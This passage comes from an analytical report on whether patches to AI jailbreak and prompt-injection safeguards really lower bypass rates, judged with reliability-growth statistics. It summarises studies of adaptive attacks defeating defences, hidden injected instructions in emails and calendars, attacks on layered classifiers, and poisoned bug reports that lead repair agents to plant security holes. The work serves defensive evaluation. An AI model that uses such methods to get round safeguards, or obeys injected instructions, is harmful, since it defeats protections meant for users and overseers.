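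A more formal rule for pass/fail tests, usually credited to the reliability engineer D. K. Lloyd, discounts an old failure more as successes accumulate after the repair. The failure counts as a fraction equal to the upper confidence limit on the failure probability, calculated from those successes alone. After 10 successful missile firings, a repaired failure would still count as 0.26 of a failure at 95% confidence. Applied to a safeguard, the rule effectively deletes the old bypass, which counts as only 0.002 of a failure after 1,500 failed attacks. Yet if the weakness let through one attempt in 3,000 and the patch did nothing, there would still be about a 61% chance that all 1,500 attacks failed. The rule suits failures that would soon recur without a repair, but most bypasses of a strong safeguard would not recur soon.

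### A bound that needs only the number of weaknesses

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996), showed how to put an upper bound on the remaining risk without fitting a discovery curve. They assumed that a program starts with *N* faults, each with its own constant failure rate, and that engineers remove each fault perfectly when it first causes a failure.

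In terms of safeguards, a weakness of rate *r* survives *T* attempts undetected with probability $e^{-rT}$. Its expected contribution to the bypass rate after the test is therefore

$$r\,e^{-rT}$$

A very rare weakness contributes little even if it survives, and a very common one almost certainly won't survive. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative, $(1-rT)e^{-rT}$, to zero gives *r* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(*eT*). No weakness can contribute more than this on average, so for *N* weaknesses

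$$\text{expected remaining rate} \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

With 10 weaknesses and 20,000 attempts, the bound is 1.8 per 10,000. Unlike Crow's projection, it doesn't depend on how many bypasses there were or when they occurred.

The bound is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so it supports much stronger claims about long tests than the fitted growth curve did. With ten weaknesses, meeting a target of 0.1 per 10,000 takes about 368,000 attempts, compared with 4.3 million on the curve. The curve gives a higher figure because it is based on an unlimited supply of weaknesses, whereas a safeguard with only ten eventually has none left.

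However, the developer has to know *N*, which is very hard to estimate for a safeguard that accepts any text. If the example safeguard started with 14 weaknesses instead of 10, the bound would be 2.6 per 10,000, which is higher than the bypass rate the red team observed before any patches. With 100 weaknesses, the bound would be 18 per 10,000.

The bound also applies to an average over many possible tests, and a particular test can turn out worse. In the worst case for the example, all ten weaknesses have a rate of one in 20,000. Six or more then have about a 12% chance of surviving the test, which would leave a combined rate of at least 3 per 10,000. A developer who needs 95% confidence would have to allow for that possibility.

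Perfect repair is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose one weakness lets through one attempt in 100, and the developer patches it after the test with a *d* of 0.7. That weakness alone would still let through 30 attempts per 10,000, about 16 times the bound. Patching during the test is safer, because later attempts would almost certainly expose a remaining weakness that large, and the developer could patch it again. A patch that introduces a new weakness also invalidates the bound, because the new weakness adds to *N* and has been tested with fewer than *T* attempts.

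### How much faults differ in size

The worst case for Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is a set of weaknesses that all have the same rate, but the rates of real software faults differ enormously. Littlewood and Strigini's figure for faults that cause an error once in 5,000 years comes from *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), by Edward Adams of IBM. Adams studied nine large software products and grouped their faults by how often they caused a problem. Each fault in the most frequent group caused a problem about once in 19 months.

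In the first of these products, fewer than 2% of the faults caused a problem at least once every five years. Multiplying the number of faults in each group by their failure rate shows how much repairs could have helped. If the product had 1,000 faults, perfect repairs to the 19 most frequent would have cut the overall failure rate by about 65%, while perfect repairs to the 342 rarest would have cut it by about 0.7%. Adams concluded that customers gained from installing fixes in advance only for the small share of faults that caused frequent trouble.

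With faults this varied, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is cautious. If repairs were perfect, it would overstate the remaining failure rate of Adams's first product by a factor of about five after 50 years of running time and about two after 500. The bound assumes that every fault has whatever rate would leave the highest expected failure rate after a test of that length, but only some of the real faults have rates close to that.

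The fix effectiveness factor, *d*, doesn't reflect these differences in size, because it measures the share of a weakness's own bypass rate that a patch removes. The patch reduces the safeguard's total bypass rate by *d* times the weakness's rate, and a single bypass is poor evidence of that weakness's rate. One bypass in 20,000 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from 0.013 to 2.8 per 10,000. If the safeguard's total rate is 2.5 per 10,000, a perfect patch could remove anywhere from about half a percent of the risk to nearly all of it, depending on where the weakness's rate falls in that range.

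## Do patches stop new attacks or only the ones already found?

The average fix effectiveness factor of 0.7 comes from Army weapons programmes, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for AI safeguards. A developer can measure a patch's effect directly by attacking the patched version, but the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. In several recent experiments, a defence stopped nearly all known attacks, but new attacks then got past it most of the time.

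### Replay, held-out variants and fresh search

Replay takes the least effort of any test. Testers send the recorded attacks to the new version and count how many get through. If the attacks that worked before still work, the patch hasn't fixed even the weakness that prompted it. Rerunning the attacks that failed before is the most direct way to notice if a retrained classifier now lets one through.

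The developer can test whether a patch stops more than the recorded attack by using held-out variants, which are related attacks kept out of the patch's training data so that the classifier can't have memorised them. The share of these variants that now fail estimates how far the fix generalises within that family of attacks.

In a fresh search, attackers who know about the patch start again on the new version and adapt as they go. Unlike replay and held-out variants, a fresh search can find weaknesses unrelated to the recorded attacks. It is also the most expensive test, and its result depends on the attackers' skill and budget as well as the safeguard.

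FAR.AI's leaderboard tests fall somewhere between replaying known attacks and searching for new ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that AI companies patch widely circulated prompts, so exact copies are less likely to work. The testers therefore recombined the mechanisms behind public attacks, which gives over 100 million possible variants. The resulting security standard still covers only static attacks, which do not change in response to the model.

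### The Gemini experiments

Google DeepMind ran versions of all three tests on its Gemini models and reported them in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that the model reads while working for a user. Prompt injection is a different problem from misuse, but it raises the same question about patches. The team collected successful attacks on Gemini 2.0, generated correct responses to them, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They left some of the tools that attackers exploit, including the calendar, out of the training data to see whether the protection would extend to them.

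The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which would mean a fix effectiveness factor of about 0.80. All the prompts involved tools that the training had left out, so this was also partly a held-out test. The team then ran three automated attack methods against Gemini 2.5 itself.

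| Attack method | Tool | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email (in training) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 0.46 |
| TAP | Calendar (left out) | 100% | 94.6% | 0.05 |
| Actor-Critic | Email (in training) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 0.38 |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar (left out) | 96.8% | 59.6% | 0.38 |
| Beam Search | Email (in training) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 0.94 |
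| Beam Search | Calendar (left out) | 98.6% | 0% | 1.00 |

The fraction removed by the same round of training ranges from 0.05 to 1, depending on the attack. The team acknowledged that they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was without the fresh search.

Each percentage is the share of test cases in which a method's best attack worked, not the bypass rate per attempt. Finding that attack took from 540 to about 125,000 queries. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with everything else that changed. The team used the same attack methods to build the training data and to test the result, and they considered the protection against other methods impossible to quantify.

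When a fresh search finds no working attack, replaying old attacks may still find one. In earlier experiments, the team added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 and compared attacks tailored to each defence with attacks made for the undefended model. The old attacks did better in 8 of 24 comparisons. The team suspected that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model much safer.

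### Why replayed attacks are not new attempts

Suppose the developer in the running example replays the 3,000 recorded attempts from version 1 on version 2, and all of them fail. Adding them to the red team's 1,500 failed attempts on version 2 would give a bound of 0.067%, well within the target. This figure is no more trustworthy than it was when the developer got it earlier by deleting the bypass.

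Testers adapt to the safeguard's responses, following up a partial answer and trying something else after a flat refusal. The 3,000 attempts therefore depended on how version 1 responded, and the same testers would soon have tried different attacks on version 2, which responds differently. Replay would be a reasonable test of version 2 on a fixed list of attacks if testers drew from that list at random, whatever the safeguard did. The Gemini experiments show how much this adaptation can matter. The 1,799 replayed prompts succeeded 18% of the time, while a search of 2,160 queries produced an attack that worked in 94.6% of calendar cases.

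The developer may also have determined the result of the replay in advance. If the recorded attacks went into the patch's training data, or if the developer refused to release version 2 until it blocked them all, a clean replay was certain or nearly so. Repeating the replay doesn't help either, because ten replays of the same record would add 30,000 failed attempts but no new attacks.

Replay can provide good evidence for a narrower claim, that the patch did no broad damage. Suppose the developer made the patch without using the 2,999 attacks that had failed on version 1, and version 2 blocks all of them too. If those attacks were independent, the Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of such attacks that the patch newly lets through. This justifies more confidence that version 2 is no worse than version 1, at least against attackers who behave like the original testers.

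Replaying each attack once is also a noisy test, because language models answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers scored ten responses to each jailbreak prompt for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. If a patch did nothing, an attack that works half the time would still have a 50% chance of failing one replay, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten in a row.

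### When replay points the wrong way

Replaying old attacks can make a new version look safer when it is easier to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran an evolutionary search for jailbreaks on four generations of Gemma, Google's openly available models. The search ran three times on each generation, and a smaller model judged whether each response was harmful. On average, 21.3% of the resulting attacks succeeded on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4.

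Mitra then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three generations, where only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. The fresh search succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, which would make the true fix effectiveness factor negative. A developer who relied on the replays alone would see a clear improvement and put the factor at 0.65 or more, because the attacks from Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 but at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3.

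The replays on Gemma 1 help explain this. Attacks that evolved on the three later models succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, and Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against attacks on models that didn't exist yet. Most of the attacks worked only on the model they had evolved on. An old attack may therefore fail on a new version just because the model has changed, even if nobody fixed the weakness. This effect is probably smaller for a routine patch, which changes a model much less than a new generation does.

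The evidence for a rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is suggestive but not conclusive. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2, but with only three runs each, no difference could reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The judge may also be unreliable, since a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra checked. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that measure 44% to 46% of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3.

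The rise and fall also appears in the paper's baseline of 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, although Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. These requests succeeded 5.2% of the time on Gemma 2, 11.3% on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4. A developer can run plain requests like these on every new version at little cost, and here they were a better warning than the replayed jailbreaks.

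### New attacks on defences that stop the known ones

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard that used one classifier to check requests to an open model and another to check its answers. Their best classifier was a general-purpose model with a few worked examples in its instructions. It cut the success rate of known attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use. The strongest of those attacks had 40 tries at each request.

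The team then developed a new attack aimed at layered safeguards, and it succeeded on 71% of the same requests. This version required the attacker to know which part of the safeguard had blocked each attempt. A second version did not need that information, because the team developed it on a stand-in safeguard before using it on the real one. It succeeded on 33% of requests, compared with 0% for the earlier attack, which had the same 40 tries at each request. A count of failed attempts on the target leaves out the work an attacker does elsewhere, such as on a stand-in.

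The classifiers could refuse 15% of harmless requests, which helped the defence but is far more than most products could tolerate. The attacker benefited because the classifier for answers saw only the finished text. The 33% attack would not work on a classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it. The 71% figure is also the result for the best of four candidate attacks.

Other defences have failed in much the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 worked by training a model on existing attacks, which is also how developers make many patches. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark and 96% under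 a search that adapted to the defence. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request in the test set.

These results show that a determined attacker can break a defence, but not how often an ordinary one would. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing budgets and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results are a reason to distrust a low success rate for old attacks, but an analyst can't use 96% as a bypass rate.

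A failed automated search is also weak evidence of safety. On a selection of test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every case. A developer who relied on the automated search would have wrongly counted nearly a third of those cases as safe.

### How far does training on a few examples reach?

The case for patching is stronger when new attacks resemble old ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking each kind quickly. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six published attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, which the team used to train or adjust the defence.

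The best method tested retrained the classifier that screens requests. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants that the team had deliberately altered. The remaining shares of the original success rate, 0.4% and 6.4%, differ sixteenfold, although the fix effectiveness factors, 0.996 and 0.936, look similar. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

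Testing on the variants also revealed differences between patches that performed similarly on familiar kinds of attack. A set of automatically written text filters cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it lost more of its effect on the altered variants than the retrained classifier did. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of attack might have chosen the filters because they are simpler.

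However, every variant belonged to one of six strategies the defence had already seen, so the experiment did not test whether training on those six helps against a seventh. The team also wrote the variants without trying to exploit the defence, and they warn that attackers who know how the method works may be able to.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later tested how long this sort of protection lasts, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed. A fix effectiveness factor that a developer measures on release day may therefore be too high a few months later.

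Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks their detector missed from 4% to 0.3% when it was allowed to flag one harmless request in 1,000. The detector learned from its own labels instead of new human ones. They say this works because public jailbreaks change slowly, and that it fails against wholly new kinds of attack. They also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it.

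How well a patch generalises also depends on the examples used to train it. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports tests of a defence on four types of attack left out of its training. The defence generalised well when its training examples came from some attacks and much less well when they came from others. One patch's success on held-out attacks is therefore limited evidence that the next patch will generalise, even if the developer makes both in the same way.

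### Software fixes that pass every test

Software engineers check a fix with regression tests, which resemble replay because they rerun cases somebody has already thought of. A fix can pass all of them and still be dangerous. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) rewrote genuine bug reports to mislead AI repair agents into adding a security hole while fixing the bug. In the worst case, 91% of the repairs that passed every test contained the planted hole. Earlier methods of misleading the agents stayed below 20%.

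These figures come from deliberate sabotage, so they don't show how often ordinary fixes are incomplete or introduce new faults. A developer's own patch history is still better evidence for that. The experiment does show that a safeguard can pass its regression tests and still have a serious new weakness. It may also be a warning for developers who retrain safeguards automatically on reported jailbreaks, since an attacker could presumably write some of the reports.

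### From held-out variants to a fix effectiveness factor

A held-out test measures *d*, the fix effectiveness factor. Suppose a tester writes 20 variants of a bypass, confirms that they all work on version 1, and sends them to version 2, where 18 fail. The best estimate of *d* is 18/20, or 0.9.

The sample is small, so the interval around that estimate is wide. Its lower end is the value of *d* at which 18 or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

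$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}d^{k}(1-d)^{20-k}=0.025$$

The lower end of the range is 0.68. The upper end is 0.99, the value at which 18 or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. The patch may therefore have left between about 1% and 32% of the weakness in place.

| Variants that worked before | Variants that now fail | Estimate of *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
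| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The calculation treats the variants as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 20 variants are four ideas with five wordings each, and the two that still work come from the same idea. If wordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to three ideas blocked out of four, for which the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.99.

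Choosing variants because they worked once also makes the patch look better than it is, since some will have worked by luck and would fail a second time even on version 1. The tester can correct for this by running all 20 on version 1 again. If 14 work the second time and two work on version 2, the estimate of *d* falls from 0.90 to 1 − 2/14, or 0.86.

Some variants also contribute more than others to the weakness's bypass rate. If attackers would use the two surviving variants as often as the other 18 combined, the patch has removed only half of that rate. Counting blocked variants gives the correct reduction only if attackers are equally likely to use each variant, or if the tester samples variants in proportion to how often attackers would use them.

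Even a perfect estimate of *d* would apply only to the weakness that the variants exploit. In the five-bypass example, raising *d* from 0.68 to 0.99 for every patch would lower Crow's projection from about 1.5 to 1.06 per 10,000, but undiscovered weaknesses account for 1.04 in both cases. In the held-out test, 18 of the 20 variants could fail against version 2 whether the safeguard had no other weaknesses or fifty.

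## Does reliability growth hold when failures are caused by attackers?

Growth curves and projections assume that failures come from a stable pattern of use. A jet engine on a test stand meets much the same stresses in month six as in month one, so if it fails less often, the repairs are the likely reason. But attackers choose which weaknesses to probe, abandon methods that stop working, study patches for hints and share the methods that work. A falling bypass rate may therefore mean a stronger safeguard or weaker attacks, and a list of bypasses and attempt numbers isn't enough to tell which.

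### How a change in attackers imitates growth

Suppose one in 1,000 skilled attempts on a safeguard succeeds, compared with one in 100,000 unskilled attempts. (The gap is invented, but in FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, expert-guided attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones.) Nobody patches the safeguard while the red team makes 40,000 attempts. The team's best testers gradually move to other work, so the share of skilled attempts halves with each block of 10,000.

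| Attempts | Skilled share | Expected bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 40% | 4.1 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 20% | 2.1 |
| 20,001 to 30,000 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 30,001 to 40,000 | 5% | 0.6 |

A Crow-AMSAA curve fitted to these expected counts has a β of about 0.63 and a current rate of 1.2 bypasses per 10,000 attempts. An analyst would read this as steady reliability growth, although the rate would go back to 4.1 when the skilled testers returned. If the blocks were in the opposite order, β would be about 1.9, and the same safeguard would seem to be deteriorating fast.

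A change in attackers can also hide a bad patch. Suppose the developer patches the safeguard after the second block, and the patch doubles the success rate of every kind of attempt. With the skilled share down from 20% to 10%, the third block would have 2.2 expected bypasses, almost the same as the 2.1 before the patch.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and showed how much the success rate of attacks can rise when only the attacks change. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, it rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adapted ones.

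### Why old trials can lose value without a patch

Better tools have the same effect as better attackers. Suppose a red team has failed 3,000 times against a safeguard, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the bypass rate. Someone then publishes a tool that makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed. The old attempts now support a bound of only 1%, the same as 300 failed attempts with the new tool would. If the tool instead makes possible a new kind of attack, the old attempts provide no evidence about it. The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months had a milder version of this problem.

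Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), used growth models to ask a related question, whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. After *t* random tests, with each fault repaired when found, the failure rate of a large system is roughly

$$\frac{K}{t}$$

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Hiding the source makes faults harder to find by some factor λ. If the testers had the source and the attackers don't, the attackers' success rate drops to $K/(\lambda t)$. But if the testers lacked the source too, their *t* tests were worth only $t/\lambda$. The two factors cancel, and the rate is *K*/*t* again. Anderson concluded that open and closed systems are equally secure in the ideal case.

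For a safeguard, this suggests that the red team's tools matter mainly in comparison with the attackers'. Suppose attackers get a tool that is ten times as effective after the red team has made 20,000 attempts. If the red team doesn't get the tool, the failure rate under attack is ten times what the testing implied. If it does, its old attempts are equivalent to 2,000 with the new tool, so it needs about 18,000 more to get back to where it was.

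Anderson then listed ways in which real testing departs from the ideal. For example, testers don't search at random. A program may seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and then show several faults soon after a second person takes over.

Attackers also need only one weakness. In his extreme example, a system has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, so the chance that they include the attacker's is about 0.1%. A safeguard with many rare weaknesses would have the same problem.

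### Measuring effort instead of attempts

One response is to replace the count of attempts with a better measure, such as the attacker's effort. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) looks for a security equivalent of reliability, matching failures with security breaches and faults with vulnerabilities. It finds no good match for operating time, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach, so it proposes using effort instead. Effort would reflect the attacker's money, time, experience and ability. A system's security could then be measured as, for example, the average effort needed for the next breach.

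In the example with the departing testers, this removes the false growth entirely. If each unskilled attempt counts as a hundredth of a skilled one, the four blocks contain 4,060, 2,080, 1,090 and 595 skilled-equivalent attempts, and the bypass rate is one per 1,000 such attempts in every block.

The factor of 100 here comes from the true success rates, which the analyst of a real record is trying to find. The analyst would have to weight attempts by something known independently, such as hours worked, pay or experience. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* expects the effort variable to be complex, because it would have to cover an attacker's education, skill and experience. The developer also doesn't see much of this effort. Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to include what an attacker learns by practising on an entirely different system,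 which is how McKenzie and colleagues developed one of their attacks on a layered safeguard.

Even a good measure of effort would not make attacks behave like random failures. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords without repeating any. With 10,000 possible passwords, the first guess has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. After 9,000 failures, the next has one chance in 1,000. The Rule of Three would put the upper bound at one in 3,000, which is too low because each failed guess leaves fewer passwords to try.

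Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first and abandon a line of attack once it seems exhausted, so their success rate should fall over time, even against a system that never changes. Littlewood and colleagues thought this decline might roughly cancel the gains from learning, leaving a constant rate. They also thought a system owner who faces many attackers in turn, each making a small effort, might reasonably treat the whole sequence as stable. They offered both ideas as conjectures and called for experiments.

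A model with one constant breach rate per unit of effort treats many small attacks as equivalent to a few large ones, but they would be very different if attackers learn as they go. Suppose a tester has no chance of success in the first 100 attempts, while learning how the safeguard responds, and a 1% chance on each attempt after that. Three hundred testers making ten attempts each would find no bypasses, while one tester making all 3,000 attempts would find about 29. A long record without bypasses from many casual testers may therefore be poor evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against one persistent attacker.

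The experiments were to use "tame" attackers, whom researchers would watch and interview. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. A red team that logs its testers' hours and methods would collect similar data.

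### Modelling each type of attacker separately

An analyst could estimate a separate rate for each type of tester if they can sort testers into types but can't say how much more a skilled attempt should count. In the example, the skilled testers' rate would be about one per 1,000 throughout, and the apparent growth would again disappear. The analyst could also combine the rates in the proportions likely among the public's attacks, instead of the red team's proportions.

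But separating attackers by type leaves much less data for the ones who matter most. Suppose that none of the last 10,000 attempts succeeded and that 500 of them came from skilled attackers. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.03% for the whole mix of attackers, but 0.6% for skilled attackers, which is twenty times higher. The types also have to be narrower than a label like "skilled" suggests, because skilled testers in one year may have tools that nobody had the year before.

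### Did finding vulnerabilities make operating systems safer?

Computer security has a much longer record of patching than AI safeguards, and researchers have tested whether that record shows reliability growth. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) used a public vulnerability database to study two closed-source systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open-source ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. If finding and fixing vulnerabilities was using up the supply, reports should have become rarer as each system aged.

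He found no clear decline in any of the four. He then grouped vulnerabilities from a wider range of programs by the year in which they first appeared, and only the 1999 group declined clearly. When he combined all 1,391 vulnerabilities, reports fell with age, fast enough to halve the supply in about 2.5 years. He considered this a best case because the combined data exaggerated the decline. His data were consistent with no depletion at all, but each system had too few vulnerabilities to rule out slow depletion.

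Rescorla also pointed out that people lose interest in old programs, which makes those programs look more reliable as they age. He could not correct for this because his only measure of search effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), got a more encouraging result from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years and 15 versions, and searched the old source code to find when each one had entered the system. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning already present in the first version. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

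They fitted seven growth models to the intervals between these reports. Only one, the Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model, both fitted the data and predicted each next interval acceptably. By its estimate, the rate of foundational reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. This supports growth models in an adversarial setting, although trying seven models and keeping the one that passes makes a lucky fit more likely. The improvement was also slow. If the same curve continued, the rate would take about 14 more years to halve again.

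The paper also estimates from the model that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. That figure is hard to interpret because the logarithmic model puts no limit on the total number of failures.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not adjust for the effort or skill of the people searching. Halving the search effort would have produced much the same drop they observed. They also sometimes had to count several vulnerabilities as one because a supplier had fixed them together, and they warn that this may exaggerate the decline.

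The study also lists the vulnerabilities in code that OpenBSD added later, which offers a partial check on effort. The table compares the first seven release periods with the last seven and omits the middle one. Each period lasted about six months.

| Vulnerabilities reported | First seven periods | Last seven periods |
|---|---|---|
| In the original version | 55 | 29 |
| Introduced later | 18 | 31 |
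| Total | 73 | 60 |

People were still finding plenty of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD near the end of the period, so a general loss of interest probably does not explain the fall in the first row. They may have shifted to newer code, where Anderson says experienced testers look first. New versions were adding weaknesses while the old ones were running out, so the total, which matters more to users, fell only from 73 to 60, a drop small enough to be chance.

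A patched safeguard could follow the same pattern, with reliability growing in the part that stays the same and new weaknesses appearing in the part that changes. A developer can check for this by keeping old versions and running every new bypass on them. If a bypass works on version 1, the weakness was there from the start. If it fails on version 1, the patch may have introduced the weakness, but this is weaker evidence because Mitra found that many attacks work only on the model they evolved on.

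The decline in OpenBSD has held up over a longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and added 1,630 from the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. The paper defines 15 attributes for each vulnerability, such as its type and when it entered the code, but like the original study, it does not measure how hard anyone had searched for the vulnerability.

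Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at the supply of labour more directly, using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and smaller numbers for two server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more workers produce more fixes, or that more vulnerabilities bring in more workers. If the first is right, a fall in fixes may only mean that fewer people were working on them.

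### Keeping the testers constant

Unlike researchers who study public reports, a red team's manager can decide who attacks, for how long and for what reward. Holding these constant across versions would remove much of the uncertainty about effort, but the same people may still perform differently on version 2. They may do better because of what they learned from version 1, or worse because they have used up their best ideas.

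Paying a fixed bounty per bypass can also fail to keep testers' effort constant. If a patch makes bypasses take twice as long to find, testers earn half as much per hour, and the most skilled, who have other offers, may leave first. If they do, the bypass rate falls both because the safeguard is stronger and because the people most likely to beat it have left, but the whole drop would appear on a growth curve as improvement in the safeguard. Paying testers by the hour would reduce this effect but give them less reason to persist with a difficult attack.

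A cleaner design is to recruit new testers from the same pool and randomly assign them to the old or new version, over the same weeks and with the same tools and pay. Any difference in the bypass rate beyond chance would then come from the patch. This would test the claim that the new version is no worse, without assuming anything about how attackers had changed since the first round of testing.

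Showing that a patch improved a strong safeguard would take many attempts. If skilled testers get past the old version ten times in 10,000 attempts and the patch halves that rate, the red team would need roughly 36,000 skilled attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. One tester making 50 attempts every day would take about four years to make all 72,000. The comparison is therefore realistic only with a large team, with automated attacks, or when the safeguard is weak enough that bypasses are common.

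## What do published safeguard records across versions show?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results for several versions of their safeguards. Neither company kept the testers, questions and rewards the same from one version to the next, so these results are much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But Anthropic's results include enough counts to try the different rules on real data, and OpenAI's show what happened after each round of attacks.

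### A prototype and a public challenge

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers to screen its models' inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype in a two-month bounty programme with about 183 active participants. They estimated from usage logs and the testers' own reports that the testers worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Testers submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. With hours in place of attempts, the Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 0.64 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or 0.93 if the testers worked only 3,242 hours.

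The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built an updated version with smaller classifiers, a broader definition of harmless content and new blocking thresholds. The updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack what was apparently the updated version, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work in a week. It also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the figure may leave out anyone who failed it. Four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

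One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, which is within the bound from the prototype. The challenge record alone gives an upper bound of 1.28 per 1,000 hours for the version tested. If the prototype's record counts in full, pooling the two records gives one universal jailbreak in about 8,400 hours and cuts the upper bound by more than half, to 0.56 per 1,000 hours.

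That requires a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the design gave little support for it, because Anthropic had retrained the classifiers and retuned them to refuse far less. Sharma and colleagues did have some evidence from replaying a sample of the bounty programme's prompts against classifiers built with the improved method. A smaller share succeeded than the 0.5% that had got past the prototype. They warned that this result might not be representative, because no tester had targeted the improved system.

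The warning was justified, because role-play, encodings and prompt injection were among the most successful strategies in the public challenge, although testers in the bounty programme had tried all three without finding a universal jailbreak. The questions, rewards and feedback to testers had also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the retuning. The prototype's record was good evidence that the general design could work, but it did not provide a usable bound for the next version.

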